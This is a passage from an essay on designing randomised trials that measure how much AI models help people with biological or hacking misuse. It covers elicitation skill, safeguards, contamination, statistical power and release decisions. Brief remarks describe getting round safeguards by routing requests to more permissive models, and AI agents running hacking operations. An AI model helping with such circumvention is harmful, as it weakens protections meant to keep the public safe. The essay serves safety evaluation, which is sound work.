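| 50% | 20% | 10 points | 263 |
| 30% | 16% | 6 points | 655 |
| 10% | 12% | 2 points | 5,138 |

The trial would need 158 people in total if training made everyone good at elicitation, but 1,310 if the researchers didn't train them. The larger figure is more than eight times the number of people who took part in the eight-week laboratory trial.

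The smaller trial answers a different question from the larger one. It would measure what the model can do for skilled users, a gain of 20 points, while the larger trial would measure what happens when ordinary users get access, a gain of 6 points. An official who applied the 20-point figure to the general public would overestimate the effect more than threefold, and applying the 6-point figure to a few determined and practised users would underestimate it by the same factor.

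Training may also fall short. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of it but still suspect that effective use takes more prompting skill than their participants had. They suggest stronger and more frequent training in future studies. Even partly successful training would save a lot of money, because raising the share of good users in the example from 30% to 50% would mean the trial needed 60% fewer people.

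Researchers can't avoid the problem by using chat logs to pick out the good users after the trial, because the control arm has no such logs. They could adjust for the people who gained nothing, as in Armitage's method, by dividing the average gain of 6 points by 0.3. This would recover the 20-point gain but increase the margin of error by the same factor, so the trial would still need 1,310 people.

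A better solution is to test everybody's skill with AI before randomisation and then not intervene further. In the example, 263 people in each arm would include about 79 good users, enough to detect the 20-point gain among them. The full sample of 526 would also give an estimate of the average gain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 12 points. A real test would misclassify some participants, so the trial would need more people, but probably still far fewer than 1,310. Paskov and colleagues heard of similar methods, including randomising people within groups with similar experience of AI.

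If a study is about novices using today's models, researchers should test participants' skill in advance and give no training. If it is about determined attackers, or the public a few years from now, they should recruit skilled AI users or train participants for weeks instead of hours.

### Which models, with which safeguards

The most explanatory approach to AI use is to have specialists write the prompts or tell participants what to ask. This comes close to measuring the best the model can offer, but the result depends on the specialists as much as on the participants. Letting participants use the AI however they choose is better for almost any question about what people would do, and a skill test can account for much of the variation between users.

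Researchers can turn safeguards off to test the worst case or leave them on to test realistic conditions, but realism is harder to achieve when a trial uses harmless stand-in tasks. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may let through nearly every question about such a task. Participants would then not meet the refusals that an attacker would meet when attempting the real task, so the result would seem more realistic than it is.

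For laboratory tasks, it is usually more honest to turn safeguards off, as Hong and colleagues did, and describe the result as uplift without safeguards. Red-teamers can separately measure how often the safeguards block truly dangerous requests. Hacking trials can leave safeguards on, because breaking into a practice network involves much the same requests as breaking into a real one.

Restricting participants to one company's protected model is also unrealistic. Anthropic discovered a platform that automatically sent sensitive requests to a more permissive model, and anyone can do this manually by opening another chatbot. A pragmatic trial should let participants switch between all publicly available models, including open models with weak safeguards.

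Companies may also change a model during the trial. While planning a study, one practitioner noticed that a model refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues write that the comparison may be unfair if some participants get the new version before others, but is still fair if everyone in the AI arm gets it at the same time. In the second case, however, the trial measures the effect of a changing product, so researchers can't attribute the effect to one model.

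Some trials add new models partway through, but this doesn't guarantee that their results reflect the latest AI. Hong and colleagues added Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week of their trial, too late to have much effect on the result. In the written biology study, only 11% of participants used the new model they were given halfway through.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the version of the model. This is right when a developer wants to know about one release, provided the developer guarantees that the model and its filters will stay the same. If the study is meant to represent a member of the public working for months, updates are part of the scenario. Researchers should then give each new model to the whole AI arm on the same day and record the date, so that they can compare progress before and after the update.

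Similarly, participants should have whatever added tools the target user could download, and custom tools should be used only in a worst-case trial. Anthropic reports that in most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, and that anyone can download software for setting this up. A hacking trial that offers only a chat window therefore now tests a weaker product than attackers use. Laboratory researchers have a milder version of this problem, because specialised biology agents make fewer mistakes than general chatbots on some kinds of analysis. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report the exact model, the active safeguards and the elicitation methods in their benchmark tests, and trials with people should report the same details.

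### AI at home and cheating in the control arm

A real user can ask a chatbot for help in the evening, while an experiment is running, or after it has failed. Banning this, as Hong and colleagues did, makes a trial less realistic but helps keep the control arm from using AI.

Paskov and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off. Long trials in natural settings resemble real use, but they give control participants more chances to use AI themselves (contamination) and allow participants in the AI arm to pass on what the AI suggested (spillover). Short, tightly controlled trials prevent both but may not reflect how people use AI.

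Supervised trials and home trials can both underestimate how much AI helps in ordinary use. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI, 30% succeed if they can use it only in supervised sessions, and 35% succeed if they can also use it at home. The true gain in ordinary use is 25 points, but a supervised trial would measure a gain of 20. A home trial would also measure 20 if a fifth of the control arm secretly used AI as effectively as the AI arm, because the control arm's success rate would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%.

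The two errors are the same size, but researchers can correct only one. If they learn that a fifth of the control arm used AI, they can divide 20 by 0.8 to get the true 25 points. They could not detect the missing 5 points from the supervised trial's data.

A realistic trial depends on finding out how many participants used AI against the rules. Some practitioners suggest an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit this without losing pay. They would then exclude those who confess, or remove rule-breakers during the study. It is better to keep the main analysis intention-to-treat and then use the confessions to adjust the estimate.

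Practical measures can keep the adjustment small. Practitioners mentioned blocking AI websites, lending participants restricted laptops and scheduling the two arms at different times. In the eight-week trial, the arms worked in separate spaces, which also reduced spillover.

If the target population is novices, researchers should supervise the laboratory work but let both arms study at home, with the AI arm using accounts that record its conversations. They could then estimate cheating by offering amnesty to participants who admit to it. If researchers only want to know whether a model can help under ideal conditions, home use adds little, and strict supervision is better.

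### Time to fail and try again

The length of a trial can change its result even if the help from AI stays the same. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with it, and earlier failures don't affect later attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points | 2.0 |
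| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 points | 1.6 |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 11 points | 1.1 |

The gain from AI is largest at a moderate number of attempts, while the risk ratio falls with each additional attempt. With 20 attempts, AI would look almost useless by the risk ratio, although it would have saved most people a lot of time. Real attempts follow this pattern less closely, since people learn from failure and many give up. If AI helps them understand what went wrong, the gain could keep growing over many more attempts.

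A short trial costs less and leaves less time for participants to drop out or for the model to change. It suits tasks that an attacker would also have to finish quickly. If the attacker is a novice with no deadline, a short trial can miss the effects of slow learning and persistence. A long trial leaves time for both, but its results may be out of date when it ends. Paskov and colleagues warn that a rigorous study of a long task can take months or years, during which the AI and even the research question may change.

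Recording when each participant succeeds makes the choice of deadline less important, because the same trial also provides results for every earlier deadline. This is how Hong and colleagues detected that the AI arm progressed faster at cell culture.

Researchers should set a trial's end date by running a pilot in which a few real novices work for as long as they need, because experts' guesses about novices have been poor. Hong and colleagues recommend larger pilots or longer trials. One practitioner proposed using AI agents as pilot participants. This would be a cheap way to find broken instructions and unintended shortcuts, but it would predict success rates badly, since simulated patients did much better than real people in the Oxford-led trial of medical chatbots. Trials of scientists can often be shorter, because scientists don't need weeks to learn basic techniques.

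Session times should also fit the needs of the experiment. A fixed four-hour session every weekday suits a laboratory's timetable, but someone working alone could return whenever an experiment needed attention. If the budget allows, participants should be able to book extra time.

Monitoring participants closely helps explain why they fail but may change how they behave. In the written biology study, giving guesses and confidence ratings every half hour may have prompted participants to reconsider their answers. Automatic logs are less intrusive, so frequent questions are best kept for a small sub-study, unless the trial is meant to study how people reason with AI.

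### What to measure and whom to count

Completing the whole task is the most relevant outcome, but it is often rare. Researchers need far fewer participants if they choose a task that about a fifth of the control arm will finish. For 90% power, detecting an increase in the success rate from 20% to 40% takes 105 people in each arm, compared with 263 for an increase from 10% to 20%. However, an easier task may leave out the step that would stop a real attacker.

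Measuring intermediate steps gives researchers more information from the same participants. In the eight-week trial, the AI arm did better than the control arm on milestones set in advance in every task except virus production, where it did slightly worse. Early progress may not lead to success, so intermediate steps work best as a secondary outcome, with a list that researchers fix before the trial starts and that includes the hardest steps.

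No task covers every route to harm, and one practitioner stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. If several routes are plausible, a trial with three tasks of moderate difficulty is more informative than one with a single long task, as long as researchers report the tasks separately as well as together. Before a trial, the same practitioner would ask specialists and decision-makers how well its task represents the real danger, so that nobody can revise the answer to suit the result.

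Written scores cost the least to collect, but long answers can inflate them, as may have happened in OpenAI's trial. In the written biology study, people with AI gave responses that were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear. The extra length could not affect marks on that study's multiple-choice questions, but it could easily impress someone grading an essay. Written scores make more sense if the target user would hand the plan to a skilled person or an automated laboratory. They should not be the main outcome for a novice who has to do the work alone.

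Time is a better measure for scientists, who might complete the task without AI. Anthropic judges uplift in hacking partly by speed and scale, and the grant application that Opus 5 drafted in an hour suggests that speed matters in research too. But Anthropic doesn't know how long the scientist would have taken to draft it without AI. A trial could measure the difference by asking scientists in both arms to plan and carry out the same harmless experiment, and recording their hours and mistakes.

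Researchers also have to decide how to count participants who drop out. For an ordinary novice, giving up is part of the scenario, so a dropout should count as a failure in the assigned arm. Hong and colleagues did this for success rates, but when they analysed time to success, they treated dropouts as people who had not succeeded yet and might have done so later. That fits a persistent attacker better, but it assumes that the people who left would have done about as well as similar people who stayed. They would often have done worse, because people tend to leave when the work is going badly. Researchers who use this method should also publish the success rate with dropouts counted as failures, and report how many people left each arm and why.

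## What each design can tell someone deciding whether to release a model

A company that has finished training a model can release it as it is, add safeguards, limit access or wait. Both the design and the result of an uplift trial affect what it can contribute to that choice.

### Four combinations of design and result

Darsaut and Raymond (2020), in *Practicing outcome-based medical care using pragmatic care trials*, explain that if a treatment fails in an explanatory trial, doctors can safely assume that it won't work in practice, because the trial's conditions favoured it. If it succeeds, they still need a positive pragmatic trial to justify giving it to ordinary patients.

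The reasoning about failure also applies to misuse, but the reasoning about success does not, because the burden of proof is different. If a developer learns that its model can help someone cause serious harm, it has a reason to act before anyone has shown that ordinary users benefit.

| Design and result | What a developer can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory, no uplift | The model probably gives little help with this task, even to capable users | Other tasks, and better ways to use the model |
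| Explanatory, uplift | Some people could do more harm with the model | How many people would manage it |
| Pragmatic, no uplift | People like the participants gain little at present | Skilled users, and ordinary users a year later |
| Pragmatic, uplift | People like the participants already gain, despite any safeguards | How much more a skilled user would gain |

A positive result in an explanatory trial shows that harm is possible, but not how often it would happen. Suppose trained participants using an unrestricted model succeed 20 percentage points more often than the control arm. If only one would-be attacker in 100 has similar skill, and safeguards stop nine out of ten of those, the average gain among all attackers is 0.02 percentage points. Even that gain could be too much if one success would kill thousands of people.

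A positive result from a pragmatic trial is the most urgent of the four. If participants used the released model, its safeguards failed to prevent the uplift, and people more skilled than the participants would probably gain even more.

### How reassuring is a null result under ideal conditions?

An explanatory trial that finds no uplift is the most reassuring of the four results, provided it had enough participants. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* explains that when researchers have made sure people use a treatment properly, they can more confidently attribute a null result to the treatment itself.

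Ciampi and Till (1980), in *Null results in clinical trials*, show how to calculate how much reassurance a null result should give. They take the odds that experts would have given against a real effect before the trial, and multiply them by a ratio. The ratio is the chance of a null result if there is no effect, divided by the chance of a null result if there is one. For a trial with 90% power and a 5% false alarm rate, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.10, or 9.5. After a null result from such a trial, someone who had thought uplift was as likely as not would put its probability at about 10%.

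The table applies this method to some less ideal trials. Each starts from a 50% chance of uplift.

| Trial that finds no uplift | Remaining chance of uplift |
|---|---|
| 90% power | 10% |
| 90% power, but a 30% chance that poor elicitation hid any uplift | 27% |
| 36% power | 40% |
| A perfect trial of one route, when AI would help with only one of five | 44% |

The eight-week laboratory trial of 2025 had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (third row). A null result from a trial that small is little evidence against an effect of that size. The last row is even less reassuring, although its trial has no errors. If researchers pick one of five routes at random, they have an 80% chance of missing the one where AI helps. An attacker who can find that route will do better than the trial results suggest.

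Elicitation is the hardest of these problems to fix because researchers can't easily tell how much better someone else would do with the same model. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the 2025 trial, notes in his post for METR that outside developers may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. Even a trial with expert users can therefore miss what people will do with the model later.

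These calculations treat all null results from a given trial alike, which discards information. Bacchetti (2010), in *Current sample size conventions*, complains that a focus on power neglects a finished study's most important results, its estimates and confidence intervals. In the 2025 trial, the control arm did slightly better than the AI arm, which is more reassuring than a large gain from AI that narrowly missed statistical significance would have been. But the confidence interval still included the possibility that AI more than doubled the success rate.

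So an explanatory null result deserves more weight than a pragmatic one, but a single trial can rarely show that a model is safe. A trial has to be very large to rule out even a moderate gain. Suppose 10% of people succeed with or without AI, and a developer wants a 90% chance that the 95% confidence interval will exclude a gain of five percentage points. By the standard formula, the trial needs about 760 people in each arm, or ten times as many as in the 2025 trial.

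### The error of the third kind

A significance test can lead researchers to conclude that two treatments differ when they don't, or to miss a real difference. Schwartz and Lellouch pointed out a third error, recommending the worse treatment. Armitage defines its probability as the chance of choosing the wrong treatment when the true difference is larger than some specified amount.

Schwartz and Lellouch thought the only error that matters in a pragmatic trial is recommending the worse treatment, because a doctor loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good treatments. Researchers can therefore accept a false alarm rate of 100% and always recommend whichever treatment did better. In an ordinary trial with a 5% significance level and 80% power, the chance of recommending the worse treatment is only about one in a million, but achieving this takes many patients, and the trial often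 ends without a recommendation.

A developer choosing between two equally inconvenient filters could need far fewer testers than an ordinary significance test requires. Suppose testers can get dangerous help 40% of the time with one filter and 20% with the other. If the developer picks the filter that does better in the trial, 28 testers for each are enough to keep the chance of picking the worse one at about 5%. An ordinary two-sided test with 80% power would need 79 for each.

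*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* reports that medical researchers don't appear to have adopted this idea, perhaps because drug companies run many trials to prove small advantages to regulators. Related methods exist, however. *Sample size calculation in randomised phase II selection trials* describes trials large enough to give at least an 80% chance of selecting the better treatment. If the results are closer than a margin set in advance, doctors choose on other grounds, such as side effects or cost. If two filters had similarly close results, a developer could choose the one that blocks fewer legitimate scientists. *Can we Save the rectum by watchful waiting or TransAnal surgery*, the protocol for a cancer trial, replaces significance testing with an estimate of the probability that each treatment is superior.

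Armitage thinks that treating a trial as a simple selection procedure goes too far, because people rarely change a treatment as soon as one trial ends, and even less often because of a small difference that isn't significant. This is a fair objection in medicine, where doctors can wait for more trials. A company with a finished model has less freedom to wait, since withholding it is also a choice, with its own downsides.

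### When one mistake costs far more than the other

An unnecessary safeguard has drawbacks, so a developer deciding whether to add one can't ignore false alarms, but missing real uplift could do far more harm.

*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019) offers a way to allow for this. It builds on earlier work by Manski and Tetenov and measures each mistake by its *regret*, the chance of making it multiplied by the harm it does. Its example is a melanoma trial that compared removing patients' lymph nodes with monitoring them by ultrasound. The trial's organisers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a five-point difference in survival, a regret of 0.17 × 0.05, or 0.0085. After counting the chronic swelling that surgery can cause, the paper calculates that 244 patients in each arm, instead of the trial's 970 or so, would have kept regret to that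 level.

The same reasoning can guide a decision about safeguards. In an invented example, a developer runs a trial with 100 people in each arm. The control arm's true success rate is 10%. There is a 20% chance that AI raises the rate to 20%, and an 80% chance that it makes no difference. The developer counts a needless safeguard as a loss of 1 unit and missing real uplift as a loss of 50.

| Rule | Chance of a needless safeguard, if AI doesn't help | Chance of missing uplift, if AI helps | Expected cost |
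|---|---|---|---|
| Never add the safeguard | 0% | 100% | 10.0 |
| Add it if the gain is significant (two-sided 5% test) | 2.5% | 49% | 4.9 |
| Add it if the AI arm does better at all | 50% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Always add it | 100% | 0% | 0.8 |

The expected loss under the significance rule is 0.2 × 0.49 × 50 for missed uplift, plus 0.8 × 0.025 × 1 for needless safeguards. That is nearly eight times the expected loss from adding safeguards whenever the trial shows any gain. With the stricter threshold of 0.005 that some guidelines recommend for causal claims, the developer would miss real uplift about 80% of the time, so that threshold would be a poor basis for deciding whether to add safeguards, though it may suit a scientific journal.

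In this example, the 5% significance rule beats acting on any gain only if missing uplift is less than about four times as bad as adding a needless safeguard. Anyone who uses a significance test to decide about safeguards is therefore making an assumption about how bad each error is, even if they haven't thought about it.

The trial also saves little in this example. Always adding the safeguard costs 0.8 units, where one unit is the cost of a needless safeguard, and the best rule in the table costs about 0.63, so the trial saves about 0.17 units. At the 2025 trial's price of $1.9 million, a trial would pay for itself only if a needless safeguard cost more than about $11 million, unless the results also informed later decisions. When a safeguard is cheap, a developer should usually add it without waiting for a trial. Trials are more useful for expensive measures, such as withholding a model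 from legitimate biologists.

### Performance now and performance later

Trial results can also mislead because trials typically measure only how well people do with a model today. Release decisions usually depend both on this and on how well people will do once they have learned to use the model.

In the earlier example, AI raised the success rate from 10% to 30%, but only for users who were good at getting help from it. If 30% of users have that skill, the average gain is 6 percentage points. If 70% have it a year later, the same model produces an average gain of 14 points. A pragmatic trial on release day could miss more than half of that later gain, even if it measured the 6-point gain perfectly.

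How far ahead a developer has to look depends on how it releases the model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards as users improve, so it mainly needs to know what they might achieve before its next review. A company that publishes the model's weights, the files needed to run it, can't take them back, so it needs to estimate the most anyone will ever get from the model, including people who retrain it to remove the safeguards. A pragmatic trial that finds no uplift is close to useless for that decision.

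Researchers can estimate present performance by testing untrained participants, and get some idea of later performance by testing participants who have practised for weeks. Repeating the trial later gives direct evidence, but by then participants will have both a newer model and more experience with AI. Giving some of them the old model would separate the effects of the two. If the old model helps people more than it did in the first trial, users have become better at using AI.

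The comparison group needs similar care. One interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues of a "boiling frog" problem, in which the reference point shifts so gradually that nobody notices a large total change. Suppose people succeed at a task 5% of the time with one model, then 8%, 12%, 17% and 23% with its successors. A company that tests each model only against the previous one will never find a gain of more than six points, even though the success rate has more than quadrupled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) avoids this problem in one of its thresholds by suggesting a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Comparing a model with its current rivals is still useful for finding out what one more release would add.

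### Lessons from running the 2025 trial

Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release, according to Righetti's post for METR. The 2025 trial needed eight weeks of laboratory work alone, during which four new leading models came out. He therefore doesn't expect companies to run a trial for every release. He proposes a separate series of thorough trials, about one every six months, to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each model are still informative. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants and give them each new model as it appeared.

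Righetti limits this proposal to releases that a company can reverse. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can strengthen its safeguards when a trial finds a problem. The proposal doesn't suit models with published weights or models so dangerous that even a few months of higher risk would be unacceptable.

Righetti thinks a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial's cost was in the same range as that of leading biology benchmarks, which he puts at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on new models, but he notes that AI models now beat most benchmarks within months. Two trials a year would cost $3.8 million at the 2025 price, and companies could share the bill. Righetti also uses the post to recruit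 for Active Site, which ran the trial, but his view of staffing fits the fact that the trial took four people more than a year.

Trials of experts will need new designs. Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define in original research than in a procedure with a known result. The work may also be more dangerous, so it needs closer oversight. Righetti wants researchers to start testing designs now, before anyone urgently needs the answer.

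His last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company waits for a positive result before starting, it will have to delay the release or run the model unprotected. Using safeguards early also gives the company time to reduce mistaken refusals. He suggests that companies think in advance about which results would trigger a safeguard.

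### What developers' frameworks ask for

The largest developers publish frameworks that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

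These thresholds are largely about uplift, but the policy doesn't prescribe uplift trials. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and says Anthropic can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic promises a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which would suit Righetti's half-yearly trials.

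The company has found trials hard to use. In a post introducing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and it had more powerful models by the time the trial ended. It added the safeguards as a precaution, as the worked example above suggests.

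Another trial with novices would now have little effect on that decision. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already assumes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A positive result would confirm this, and a null result would have to be very precise to justify removing the safeguards. But better evidence could change a decision about the higher threshold. In the card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model fell short of that threshold, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The laboratory trials at Active Site and Los Alamos recruited novices, so they provide little evidence about such attackers.

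OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the High threshold for biology could mean enabling anything from 0.01% to 100% of novices to create a threat. Two people could therefore accept the same trial result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

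OpenAI explains in a 2026 post that a model can reach the Critical threshold for hacking, which isn't about uplift, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention". A trial with human participants can't settle whether a model does this alone. For biology, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions laboratory uplift studies as further research, but the company was already putting safeguards in place without waiting for them.

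Both companies therefore use uplift trials as supporting evidence. The trials would be easier to use if each framework specified the target user, the smallest gain that matters and the period the decision covers. Without these details, researchers can't calculate how many participants they need, and a company can decide what a result means after seeing it.

### Three ways to combine designs

One strategy is to run a best-case trial first, and a realistic one only if the first finds uplift. Cancer researchers in the 1960s reasoned similarly. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* quotes the statistician Marvin Schneiderman, who distinguished trials for finding out whether a drug has enough promise from trials for deciding how to treat the next patient. A best-case trial can need far fewer participants. In the example of users with different levels of skill, a trial needed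 158 people if all of them could use AI well, and 1,310 if only 30% could.

This strategy leaves false negatives unchecked. If the researchers choose the wrong route to harm or elicit the model badly, the first trial shows no uplift and testing stops. This may be acceptable for a drug, since the usual consequence is a missed treatment, but in misuse research a false negative is worse than a false positive. A developer using this strategy should have a separate team try to elicit more capability from the model before it accepts a null result.

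Researchers could instead run a single trial with three arms: a control arm, an arm given only the model, and an arm given the model along with weeks of practice and help with prompting. The difference in results between the two AI arms would show how much skill matters, and so how much uplift might grow as ordinary users improve. In medicine, Glasziou and colleagues similarly argue for meeting explanatory and pragmatic aims within one trial.

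However, the unguided comparison would usually be too imprecise to be useful. Suppose each arm has 100 people, and the success rates are 10% in the control arm, 16% in the unguided arm and 30% in the guided arm. The guided arm's gain of 20 points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 31 points, while the unguided arm's gain of 6 points would have one from about −3 to 15. A company might then announce that ordinary users gained nothing significant, when the trial was too small to tell. Researchers can reduce the problem by putting more people in the unguided and control arms, but that removes much of the saving from running one trial.

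The third strategy is to give every new model cheap tests and use an occasional laboratory trial to find out what the scores mean. This is close to Righetti's proposal, and it is the only strategy of the three that can keep up with new releases. The tests can be based on real decisions instead of exam questions. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, tested 2026 models on choices that had misled participants in the 2025 trial's cloning task. Each laboratory trial could supply more such decisions for testing later models.

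The link between test scores and laboratory success may not last. By 2025, models were beating virologists on written questions, yet novices who used them were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than novices who didn't. Researchers can't tell from this one comparison how uplift changes as scores rise. Even with several comparisons, the relationship could change when models start to analyse photographs, ask users for missing details or control laboratory equipment. Developers might also train their models on tasks that resemble the tests, which would raise the scores more than the models' usefulness.

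For models that a company can withdraw, cheap tests combined with regular laboratory trials are still the best choice, because weak evidence about current models is more useful than a precise result about obsolete ones. The trials should have both guided and unguided arms if researchers can afford enough participants, and only a guided arm otherwise. If a model's weights will be published, a best-case test should come first, and a null result should count as evidence against uplift only if the trial was large and covered several routes to harm. A realistic trial could follow the release, but it would be too late to change the decision.
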